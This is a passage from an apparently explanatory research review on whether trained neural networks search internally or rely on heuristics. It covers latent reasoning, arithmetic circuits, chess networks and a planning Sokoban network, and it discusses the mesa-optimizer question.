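Parity steps are also one-to-one, as with a prime modulus, because changing any one of the 16 secret values changes the answer. Incompressible steps can therefore survive inside the network once they are no longer written, but the conditions here were very favourable. The written steps were grouped into four rounds, and the network had one layer for each. The researchers also fixed in advance which layer would produce which round, and trained only the part of the network that decides where each position gets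 its information. Training had to find the correct pairs, but the progression through the layers was partly built in.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, found a surviving calculation with much less built in. They used stepwise removal to teach a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers, and it got every answer right. Networks with two and 12 layers that were trained only on answers each got less than 1% right.

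The hundreds digit of a product depends on three multiplications (hundreds by ones, tens by tens, and ones by hundreds) and on whatever carries over from the columns to the right. In the trained network, the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the sequence. The second layer then collected the results it needed for each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues worked this out from attention maps averaged over 1,000 problems. Using probes, they could also read the running total for each column much more accurately in this network than in the one trained on answers alone.

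To check that the running total mattered, they trained another network without written steps but with an extra reward for representing that total. It learned to multiply perfectly.

This helps explain how GPT-2 Small could have kept its accuracy on nine-digit multiplication after Deng and colleagues removed hundreds of written tokens. At least on four-digit numbers, the network does many of the multiplications in parallel. It gathers products of single digits column by column, whereas the written steps it was trained on multiplied the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time and then added up the rows, as in school. An exact procedure survived, but a researcher who looked only for the written row totals could easily have missed it.

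The evidence is more mixed for grade-school word problems. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) examined CODI and Coconut, the latter a method that replaces written steps with latent ones in stages. They used the logit lens to list the ten most likely tokens at each latent step, then searched these lists for a complete correct solution, which could also use numbers from the question. They found one for 65% to 93% of the problems the models got right and 24% to 36% of those the models got wrong. When they searched for solutions to unrelated problems instead, they found one only 2% to 8% of the time, even in the best of five attempts.

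Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that this correlation doesn't prove that the models used the steps. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) support this caution in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They trained a control network in the same stages as Coconut but gave it fixed, learned tokens in place of its own activations. Correct intermediate results were readable in this network too, more often than in CODI. The readable steps therefore don't depend on feeding activations back into the network, although accounts of latent reasoning had suggested that they do.

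The latent steps did affect the answers. When Aswal and colleagues removed these steps, accuracy on word problems fell from 35.7% to 7.7% for Coconut and from 41.8% to 25.6% for CODI. The control's accuracy fell only from 26.4% to 21.4%, although its intermediate results were easy to read.

### From calculation to search

These tasks are all fixed calculations, in which the network never has to generate, compare or abandon alternatives. They test whether a network can carry out a series of dependent steps internally, which is useful for search, but they don't test search itself.

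A network can also have one of these abilities without the other. A network that fails on a 31-step chain might still be able to compare a dozen three-step plans side by side, since that takes more width than depth. Conversely, the parity network performs four rounds of calculation perfectly but cannot compare options. Failure on long chains is therefore some evidence against deep internal search, but very little evidence against broad, shallow search.

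The closest existing test uses ProsQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) gives a small example. Every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. If Rex is a dax, is Rex a blicket or a gorple? From "dax", "wug" leads to the answer and "zug" leads nowhere. A solver that doesn't know which to follow has to explore both, so the puzzle involves a choice between candidates, but the written steps used in training show only the correct path.

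Coconut's developers reported that its latent steps explored several paths at once, much like breadth-first search. Later experiments cast doubt on this. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used Coconut's method to train four existing language models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the latent steps after training lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. Under the logit lens, the final answer dominated from the first latent step, whereas in a model that wrote out its reasoning, the next correct link in the chain dominated until the end. The researchers conclude that the models had learned a shortcut, finding the answer in one forward pass and then copying it through the latent steps.

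Aswal and colleagues found the supposed signs of breadth-first search even in their control network, which could not feed its activations back. Removing the latent steps barely changed the accuracy of either Coconut or CODI on these puzzles.

The word "shortcut" can mislead here because the networks may still have used search to solve the puzzles. These results show that the networks didn't need their latent steps, but they could have compared paths while processing the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe mention this possibility, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues say their experiments don't address whether the models internalized the steps.

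Training on written steps improved accuracy. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's tests, GPT-2 Small solved 76.0% of the puzzles after training on answers alone and 98.0% after Coconut training. They then trained models that could answer directly, with written steps or with latent steps, so that all three modes shared the same training data. The accuracy of direct answers was within half a percentage point of that of latent answers. As with Dualformer, the benefit of the written steps carried over to direct answers, and nobody has established how the network produces them. It may do something simpler than search, since each puzzle names its two possible answers and the network only has to tell which one is connected to the starting point.

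Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found different behaviour in small networks that they trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles. A two-layer network solved 94.5% of them with its latent steps and 13.8% without. At each step, the logit lens gave the most weight to the correct next link but considerable weight to the other neighbours, even in networks that had first learned to write out the correct path.

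This result comes the closest of these to showing a network that keeps track of several candidates after its written steps are gone. But the network might put weight on the wrong neighbours because it is uncertain about the next link, rather than because it is comparing where each one leads. Patching could help distinguish these explanations. If the network compares candidates, strengthening a rejected neighbour in the activations should sometimes change the path it follows.

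### Search traces with dead ends

Testing the inference from trained search would require a different experiment. Researchers would train a model on traces that include abandoned options, train it to answer without writing out such traces, and then examine its activations. No published study appears to have done this.

Some studies come close to testing this. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) studies networks trained on the records of programs that try an option, hit a contradiction and back up. The decision to back up should depend only on the current state of the puzzle, but the networks' decisions also depended on how they had reached it. The record of the search remained in the input throughout these experiments, so the results concern how a network uses a written search, not what is left when the search is no longer written.

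*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) describes a model trained on traces of depth-first search, which follows one option as far as it goes before trying another. After further training by reinforcement learning, the model solved nearly 70% of test problems, compared with 57% for the search program that had produced its training data. Counts of the wrong turns in the model's written output showed that its strategy had moved away from the original. This is good evidence that a model can improve on a search it was taught, but here too the model wrote out its search.

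*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) reports exploration and backtracking in a model's activations. The model developed this behaviour without being shown search traces, so the result bears on whether search can arise untaught, not whether a taught search survives.

Dualformer would suit the missing experiment because it learned from A* traces and can answer without writing one. While it answers directly, researchers could probe its activations for the costs of squares that A* would list but never explore, such as (1, 1) in the three-by-three maze. If they found these costs, they could patch the activations so that the encoded cost of a rejected square is lower than that of the chosen one. If the network still compares its options, it should then sometimes take the other route.

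## Why might training favour heuristics over search?

Nobody has yet checked whether a model like Dualformer internally represents the costs of squares it rejected. We can predict the result partly from theory and partly from how networks handle related tasks. The theory starts with a choice between amortization, which does the computation during training, and search, which does it anew for each problem.

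### A formula for the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues turned this choice into a small formula. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options still in play, so picking one route out of eight takes three bits. The formula has four quantities:

- P is the total optimization that training can apply, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
- N is the number of different situations the network will face, each of which needs a completely different policy.
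- x is the amount of search that the trained network carries out in each situation.
- f(x) is the amount of optimization that training must spend to produce a network capable of that much search.

Whatever remains after building the search, P − f(x), goes into tuning heuristics. Training has to divide this remainder among all N situations, so each one gets (P − f(x))/N. Search needs no such division, because the network applies all of it to the situation at hand. The total optimization behind each action is therefore

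(P − f(x))/N + x,

and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest.

In an invented example, P is 1000 and f(x) is 10x², so each extra bit of search takes more training to build than the last. At a given x, adding a little more search uses 20x of P per bit gained, which removes 20x/N per bit from the heuristics in each situation. The gain and the loss are equal when 20x/N = 1, so x = N/20.

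| Case | Search (x) | From heuristics | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 20 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| N = 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| N = 200, x at most 2 | 2 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5 |

With 20 situations, training can tune good heuristics for each one, and search adds almost nothing. With 200, the heuristics get so little tuning that it is better to put the whole budget into search, which doubles the total.

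Hubinger and colleagues note that x has a maximum, because a network has limited computing power when it runs. Removing a written trace in effect lowers that maximum, because a network that could spread its search over hundreds of forward passes now has to fit it into one. If one pass has room for only two bits of search, heuristics supply the other 4.8 of the 6.8 bits, even though search would have supplied all of them given enough room. Finding mostly heuristics in such a network is therefore not evidence that training favours them when the network has more time.

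The formula predicts that some search will remain, up to the limit. That changes if training must use some bits before the network can search at all, a requirement the original model leaves out. Suppose this takes 400 bits. With 200 situations and no limit on x, a network that searches still does better, reaching about 7.7 compared with 5 for pure heuristics. With x limited to two bits, it reaches only 4.8, so pure heuristics do better. A tight enough limit could therefore remove search altogether.

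The weakest assumption is that every situation needs a completely different policy. In most tasks, a rule learned in one situation helps in many others, so training doesn't have to divide its effort as finely as the formula suggests. Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model and admit that N is vague, because an environment can be divided into situations in many ways. They also expected heuristics to be the default for many 2019 models, because developers used far more computation to train a network than to run it. Amos similarly says that direct prediction works best when the solutions are predictable and the range of problems is not too large.

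### Simplicity, speed and small improvements

Training is also biased toward certain kinds of program, with some biases favouring search and others favouring heuristics. A bias toward short descriptions favours search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a single long maze. A list of every turn would be long, but a general procedure for solving any maze is fairly short. A strong bias toward short programs might therefore produce a search even if the network only ever saw one maze.

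Neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data, and developers often add a penalty on large weights, which also favours simplicity. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which networks first memorized answers to reasoning problems and much later switched to a general method. Smaller starting weights and heavier penalties on large weights each made the switch happen sooner. But simplicity favours search mainly over long lists of memorized answers. A crude heuristic such as "turn towards the exit unless blocked" is shorter than any search procedure, so a preference for simplicity favours the heuristic wherever it is accurate enough.

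Limited running time favours heuristics, because a search has to do its work after the problem arrives. Along these lines, Hubinger and colleagues speculate that, for any given problem, neither the smallest circuit that solves it nor the one with the fewest layers can be a mesa-optimizer. They expect search to be more likely in a system that can save intermediate results and return to them, since it has more time to finish. A language model can do this when it produces a written trace.

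The third pressure comes from gradient descent, which moves in small steps and so can reach an algorithm only by a path of nearly steady improvement. Hubinger and colleagues call this property reachability, and think that a large part of a search algorithm might have to be in place before it brings any benefit. For example, a network that lists candidate routes but can't yet compare them scores no better for listing them, whereas each new heuristic helps as soon as it appears.

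Training on search traces largely avoids the reachability problem, because it rewards the network for every correct line of the search instead of only for the answer. Removing the traces then makes the time limit much tighter. If a network really learned to search from its traces and then fell back on heuristics when they were removed, the time limit would be the more likely reason. That result would provide little evidence about whether gradient descent can find a search without training on traces.

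### What a fixed number of layers rules out

A forward pass strictly limits the number of sequential steps a model can take. Each layer can do a lot in parallel, but any step that needs an earlier result has to happen in a later layer.

Complexity theorists have made this precise with a class of problems called TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits that have a fixed number of layers, use gates that can take a majority vote, and grow only moderately in size with the input. Transformers with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in this class, according to results collected in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Deciding whether two points in a graph are connected is probably not in TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) calls this a common conjecture and infers that a transformer without a chain of thought should be unable to solve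 the problem directly for graphs of every size. A maze poses the same problem, since its squares are points and the exit is reachable only if a path connects it to the start.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to search in general. It defines search as a process in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results so far. One forward pass can apply a fixed sequence of operations, but it can't keep choosing new ones until it succeeds. Writing out steps removes this limit. In an idealized setting, a transformer that writes enough steps can imitate any computation of that length.

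These results concern inputs of unlimited size, so they don't rule out solving large problems of bounded size. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how large a problem a given number of layers can handle. By their construction, 32 layers are enough to decide connectivity in any graph with up to 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for about 2.1 billion. Between those depths, every two extra layers double the size of graph the network can handle. Making the network wider instead is impractical, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the input.

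A few layers can trace long paths because the network doesn't have to follow them one step at a time. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, analysed a simplified transformer in which each layer joins three known stretches of path end to end. It finds every connection of up to three steps after one layer, up to nine after two, and up to 27 after three. They proved that their design can't do better than this tripling.

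A*, by contrast, has to explore one square at a time. A network with a few dozen layers is therefore unlikely to reproduce a trace of several thousand such steps, in order, in a single forward pass. It might still find the same route by examining many stretches of the maze in parallel, which could include comparing alternatives, so the limit on depth doesn't rule out other forms of search.

Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also show only that suitable weights exist. The experiments are more informative about whether training finds them.

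### Arithmetic from many small rules

The best-known evidence that large language models rely on heuristics comes from simple arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with about 6 to 70 billion parameters: two versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models problems such as "226 − 68 =" and used activation patching to find the parts that produced the answer. In Llama 3 8B, which they examined most closely, these parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

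In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the total) were enough to get the right answers. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range a little more likely. Others responded when the first number was even, or when it fell within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer, but together they can narrow it down. If one rule favours answers from 150 to 180 and another favours answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 fit both, and a few more rules can narrow these to 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

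An automated procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a recognizable rule. To test whether the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems where that rule applied, and by less on other problems. Each problem draws on several rules, so removing one did not make accuracy collapse.

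The rules also appeared early. Pythia's developers saved copies of the model throughout training, so Nikankin and colleagues could check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They found no sign of this, starting with the first copy that was good at arithmetic, at step 23,000 of 143,000. At every stage, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This is what we would expect from the reachability argument, since each small rule improves the score by itself, so training can add them one at a time.

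The result may depend on how these models receive numbers. Llama 3 8B receives any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't get the separate digits it would need for column arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues say that models that receive one digit at a time might behave differently. Bai and colleagues' multiplication network received separate digits and learned an exact column-by-column procedure, although its training also included written steps.

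The study shows that ordinary training can produce a model that uses a collection of approximate rules even when an exact procedure exists. It is weaker evidence that this would happen on a task where approximate rules score badly.

### The same network with different data

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer GPT-2 networks from scratch on chains of one to five additions and subtractions modulo 23, without written intermediate steps. The networks learned either a stepwise procedure or a shortcut, depending on the order of the sentences in their training data.

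When the lines were in the order needed for the calculation, the network solved every problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, though it had never trained on problems that long. Activation patching showed that it finished each step at the end of the corresponding line and passed the result to the next line. When the researchers stopped it from drawing on earlier lines, it could no longer solve the problems.

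They then shuffled the lines. The network trained on this data solved only about 40% of five-step problems, and its accuracy depended heavily on how many lines subtracted a variable, as in b = 3 − a. For example, if a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, a network can get c by adding and subtracting the numbers as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, without working out b. If the second line is b = 3 − a instead, that method still gives 9, but the correct answer is −1, which is 22 modulo 23.

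| Variables subtracted in a five-step problem | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, lines in forward order | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

The stepwise network's accuracy barely changed as the number of subtracted variables rose, even on seven-step problems.

The shortcut left many errors for training to correct. A quarter of the steps after the first subtracted a variable, so only about 32% of five-step problems (0.75 to the fourth power) contained no such step, and the network failed most of the others. The errors persisted with more data and different models. This suggests that training failed to find a stepwise method for shuffled lines, or that such a method did not fit into 12 layers, rather than that training favoured the shortcut over an equally available alternative.

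Large language models showed the same weakness when Lin and colleagues told them to answer immediately. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when both of the later lines subtracted a variable. It was higher on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables. The researchers tested only models from 2024, and they inferred the shortcut from the models' errors without examining activations.

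Ye and colleagues' work on connectivity helps explain why the data matter so much. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points, and the networks became almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But the networks got almost no graphs entirely right when the graphs were made of two separate chains of ten points. Lack of depth did not cause this failure, because the longest path in such a chain has nine steps, which is within the limit for two layers.

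The networks had learned to call two points connected if both had many links. Ye and colleagues traced this rule to training graphs with paths too long for the network to follow. A two-layer network that traces paths will wrongly find no connection between points 15 steps apart, even if it traces perfectly. Training can correct this error only by strengthening a rule that ignores paths, which then causes errors on easier graphs too. For the simplified transformer, they proved that training strengthens path tracing when most examples are within the network's reach, and link counting when too many are beyond it. When they removed the overly long paths from the training data, both the simplified and the standard networks learned the exact method.

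If an experiment removes search traces but includes puzzles that need more steps than one forward pass can hold, training will push the network towards heuristics, even on puzzles small enough for it to search. A fairer test of whether training preserves search would use only puzzles that fit within the network's depth. Pan and colleagues also describe work in which further training moved language models from guessing by surface plausibility to retrieving each intermediate fact in turn, so a network that starts with a shortcut may not keep it.

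### Chess by imitation

Chess is a harder test for the theory because good play seems to require search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave chess as an example of a task where tuned heuristics were not enough. They wrote that if an ordinary network could learn to play well at all, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which follows possible moves and replies as they branch.

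Ruoss and colleagues later trained their chess networks on 15.3 billion evaluations by Stockfish, each produced by 50 milliseconds of search. Run one after another, these searches would have taken about 24 years. The largest network has 16 layers, and training compresses the results of these searches into its fixed weights. The table compares it with Stockfish and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. The ratings come from a tournament among the programs, and each puzzle requires a full sequence of correct moves.

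| Player | Explicit search | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, with 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Memorizing positions can't explain the network's success, since fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. But a forward pass in these networks doesn't fully replace explicit search. The network remained about 400 points below the engine it imitated, and Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether a larger network would close the gap. Leela gained more than 550 points from explicit search.

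Among smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters, increasing the depth from eight layers to 16 raised the share of puzzles solved from 79.5% to 81.3%, but increasing it to 32 lowered the share to 79.5% again. If the networks had been using each additional layer to look further ahead, the deepest should have done best. However, the deeper networks were also narrower, which may have cancelled out the benefit of the extra layers.

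The network's rating of 2895 against humans also needs some caution, since it was rated only 2299 against other programs online. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested the networks in slow games.

A network that relied on heuristics tuned to ordinary chess should play worse when the game changes. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested this with a network the same size as Ruoss and colleagues' largest, trained to copy Stockfish's moves. Against five weakened versions of an engine that searches, it came third of the six players in ordinary chess. It came fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns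 and no king, it came last, although about 96% of its moves were legal.

The drop fits the heuristic account, but a network that searched might also play worse in Horde. It would still need to judge the positions it reached, and judgements learned from ordinary chess would be unreliable in a game where Black wins by capturing every pawn. Chess960 is the better test because the aim of the game stays the same, but the evidence there is mixed. The network's online rating was 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in ordinary chess. That rating mostly measures how it does against people and other bots, and Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorized patterns and so play worse in the unfamiliar game.

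The way researchers train and run these networks also reduces the need for internal search. Stockfish has already searched each training position, and the program around Ruoss and colleagues' network compares the legal moves for it. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a network would benefit less from learning to search if the surrounding program already did so. Miłosz and colleagues also distinguish copying a search's output from learning to play well without search. They took a network trained to imitate Leela's search and trained it further through self-play, in which it chose every move in a single forward pass. Its puzzle score rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed about the same or improved slightly.

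A network can also use both heuristics and look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found that in one of Leela's networks, which represents future moves, a learned preference for safe play sometimes overrides the winning move the network has already identified.

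## Has any network learned to search internally without being taught to?

The best counterexample so far to the idea that training always favours heuristics over search is a small network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle on which Lehnert and colleagues trained Searchformer. It learned from rewards alone, without seeing a search trace or even a solution. It earned 10 points for finishing a puzzle and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every move.

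The network has 1.29 million parameters. Its three main layers run three times before each move, giving nine layers of computation in sequence. It is also recurrent, meaning that it carries activations over from one move to the next, so it can continue a computation it began earlier. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the network plans by reading its activations and weights directly.

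### How the Sokoban network stores a plan

Each main layer keeps 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each square of the puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of the 96 channels hold parts of a plan, and they call these path channels. About half of the path channels each stand for a single direction. A high number in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will go down when it next moves. If a box has to move two squares down and then two squares right, a down channel is high on the first two squares of the route and a right channel is high on the next two.

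Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then copies it into a short-term channel.

To check that the network relies on these channels, the researchers erased what the channels had carried over from the previous move, so the network had to work it out again from the current board. This lowered the share of puzzles it solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%. The groups differ in size, but erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. The researchers also edited the plan in the channels for the boxes and the worker, which made the network take a different move of their choosing in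 88.1% of cases.

### How it builds the plan

The network updates its channels with kernels, small sets of weights that it applies identically at every square. A kernel computes a square's next value from that square and its neighbours.

The plan starts with a set of kernels that respond to the picture of the board and produce high activations on squares beside the boxes and targets. Extension kernels then lengthen each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Other kernels let a path turn by passing its activation from one direction's channel to another's. These have smaller weights than the extension kernels, so a path usually goes straight for as long as possible. Walls and targets add negative values, which stop a path from running into a wall or past a target.

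The same kernels also undo mistakes. The researchers built a 20-by-20 puzzle in which a path growing backwards from the target reaches a junction, continues straight to a wall, turns, and meets a second wall. The second wall puts a strong negative number at the end of the path, and the extension kernels carry this number back along the squares they had just filled. As the dead end fades, the plan switches to the other branch from the junction, which leads to the path growing from the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the second wall to be positive, the dead end survived and the network planned a route through the wall. In cases from 512 other puzzles, the same intervention stopped the plan from fading 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels and 48.9% of the time in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.

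A box may still have more than one open route. In another test puzzle, a box could take two equally long routes, down and then right or right and then down. Both appeared in the channels at first, with similar strength on the box's square. The short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at each square, so the slightly stronger direction weakened the other and soon eliminated it. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect the down and right channels, both routes stayed active.

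Taufeeque and colleagues list four components that every search algorithm needs. The table compares these components in A*, the algorithm whose traces Searchformer was trained on, with their nearest equivalents in the Sokoban network.

| Component | A* | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of states | List of positions reached | Numbers on the squares of the path channels |
| Model of what each action does | Rules of the puzzle | Extension kernels, with negative numbers at obstacles |
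| Rule for what to explore next | Lowest total of steps taken and estimated steps left | Every open end at once, straight on before turning |
| Rule for choosing a plan | Shortest complete path | Strongest activation, usually from the first path to connect |

### Does the result hold in other networks?

The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting points and used an automatic method to label their channels. The method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original network. All four had the extension kernels and the competition between directions, although the pattern of competition was cleaner in some than in others. In the original network, this competition took shape between 10 and 19 million moves into a training run of 2 billion.

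*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a separately trained network of the same design. One of its five authors also worked on the path-channel study, so the two studies are not fully independent. The paper counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The researchers used probes to read the network's plan as it developed. In their examples, the network forms an obvious route, then replaces it with a longer one when the first turns out to be blocked, while other parts of the plan grow in parallel from boxes and targets. The researchers could also make the network form and carry out plans they chose by editing its activations.

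The examples alone would be weak evidence of evaluation, since a network could replace one plan with another for many reasons. The kernels strengthen that evidence by showing what makes a blocked route fade. Planning from both ends is easy to overlook. When Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI research agents a trained Sokoban network, the agents rediscovered about three quarters of Bush and colleagues' findings but missed this one.

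The network also plans better when it has more time. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, an earlier study of the original network, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) raised its solve rate by 4.7% by letting it run for six extra steps, without penalty, before its first move. Without these steps, it often walks in a circle at the start of a puzzle without touching a box, although every move lowers its score by 0.1 points. The extra steps removed about 75% of this early pacing. When the researchers allowed the network to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, it did so in place of much of the pacing. It had apparently learned from its reward to delay in order to plan.

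The method carries over to puzzles larger than the 10-by-10 training boards, once a simpler output stage replaces the original, which accepts only that size. The network solved 64 of 484 puzzles that were larger in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that were no larger than the training boards. It fails on long winding routes because the numbers in the path channels fade with distance. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted from the mechanism that stronger kernels would help. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 increased the width of the largest zigzag puzzle it could solve from 15 squares to 25, a predictable improvement that would be unlikely from a collection of rules tuned to small boards.

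### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

In a 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network is a mesa-optimizer. They claim to settle whether agentic mesa-optimizers, meaning ones that choose actions, exist. Yet in a 2024 paper they had concluded, with low confidence, that the same network does not search. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value.

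The researchers had three reasons for doubt in 2024. A probe trained to read the value of each plan had failed. The extra time a puzzle needed did not rise with the number of positions A* explores on it. The network sometimes swapped one plan for another, but they had found no sign that it held two at once or had a way to choose between them.

The later work largely answers the third point by showing two routes in the channels at the same time and identifying the kernels that select between them. The mismatch with A* also matters less, because we would not expect a method that extends many paths at once from both ends to take longer on the puzzles where A* explores more positions.

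The numbers in the path channels determine which route the network takes, but they don't measure a route's value the way the reward does. The researchers showed this with a box that had two routes to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When they filled in most of both routes in the network's activations, leaving two squares to go on each, the network chose the longer one. When they left three squares to go on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one. The network takes the route that connects first and most strongly. Short routes normally connect sooner, so it usually picks them without comparing lengths.

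Taufeeque and colleagues treat this as a harmless difference between the mesa-objective and the training reward, which penalized every move. The network generates candidate routes, rejects those that are blocked and selects among the rest, which is enough to count as internal search. A sceptic could answer that a race between paths is not an evaluation, but whether a plan would work is surely part of its predicted outcome, so rejecting a route because it is blocked does evaluate it.

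The stronger term, "mesa-optimizer", is harder to justify, because Hubinger and colleagues require the system to represent its objective explicitly. In this network, the goal of getting boxes onto targets is spread across the kernels that start paths at targets, the negative numbers at walls and the competition between directions. It isn't clear that any part of the network represents the goal separately from the method of reaching it. An experiment could test this by altering the channels that mark the targets and checking whether the same machinery then plans routes to somewhere else.

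The demonstrated competition is also local. It determines which way a box should leave a square, whereas a full solution has to assign four boxes to four targets in a workable order. Taufeeque and colleagues say they can't yet explain how the network switches between boxes, and that small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a puzzle sometimes make its plan worse. So there is good evidence that the network searches among routes, but not that it compares whole solutions.

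### Look-ahead in Leela

The other well-studied case is the network that chooses moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, run without the engine's tree search. The network is a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token, so researchers can examine the activations for one square at a time.

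This Leela network was trained on the results of a search, though not to carry one out. An earlier Leela network had played games with the help of a tree search, which visits promising moves more often than poor ones. For each position in those games, the new network learned to predict what share of the visits each move had received. Its training data did not include the tree of moves and replies. Leela is therefore a less pure example of untaught search than the Sokoban network, but a closer parallel to models like Dualformer when they answer directly.

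Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, h4 should affect its choice of first move, although that move doesn't involve h4.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly, in a way that changed Leela's preference a lot and the weaker network's little. They then copied activations from the altered board into Leela's run on the original, one square at a time. In the middle layers, patching the square of the third move (counting both players' moves) had a large effect, equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Patching any other square had a much smaller effect, except for the altered square and the first move's destination.

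They also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Blocking that one connection had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe could read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

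Jenner and colleagues found strong evidence that Leela looks ahead along one line of play, but they did not test whether it compares several lines, which they would call search. They also chose puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

Even so, Jenner and colleagues point out that Ruoss and colleagues' chess network resembles Leela in design and strength, and suggest that it may look ahead too.

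### Longer lines and alternatives

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's own third and fourth. The fifth move affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. The seventh had only a faint effect, and Cruz suggests that it is near the limit of how far the network can look ahead. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified also carries information back from these later moves, so Leela seems to reuse part of the same mechanism at different distances.

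Cruz then tested whether Leela compares lines, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which it gave roughly equal probability. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if Leela compares where the lines lead. However, a network that recognized two tactical patterns and scored them separately would respond the same way, and Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

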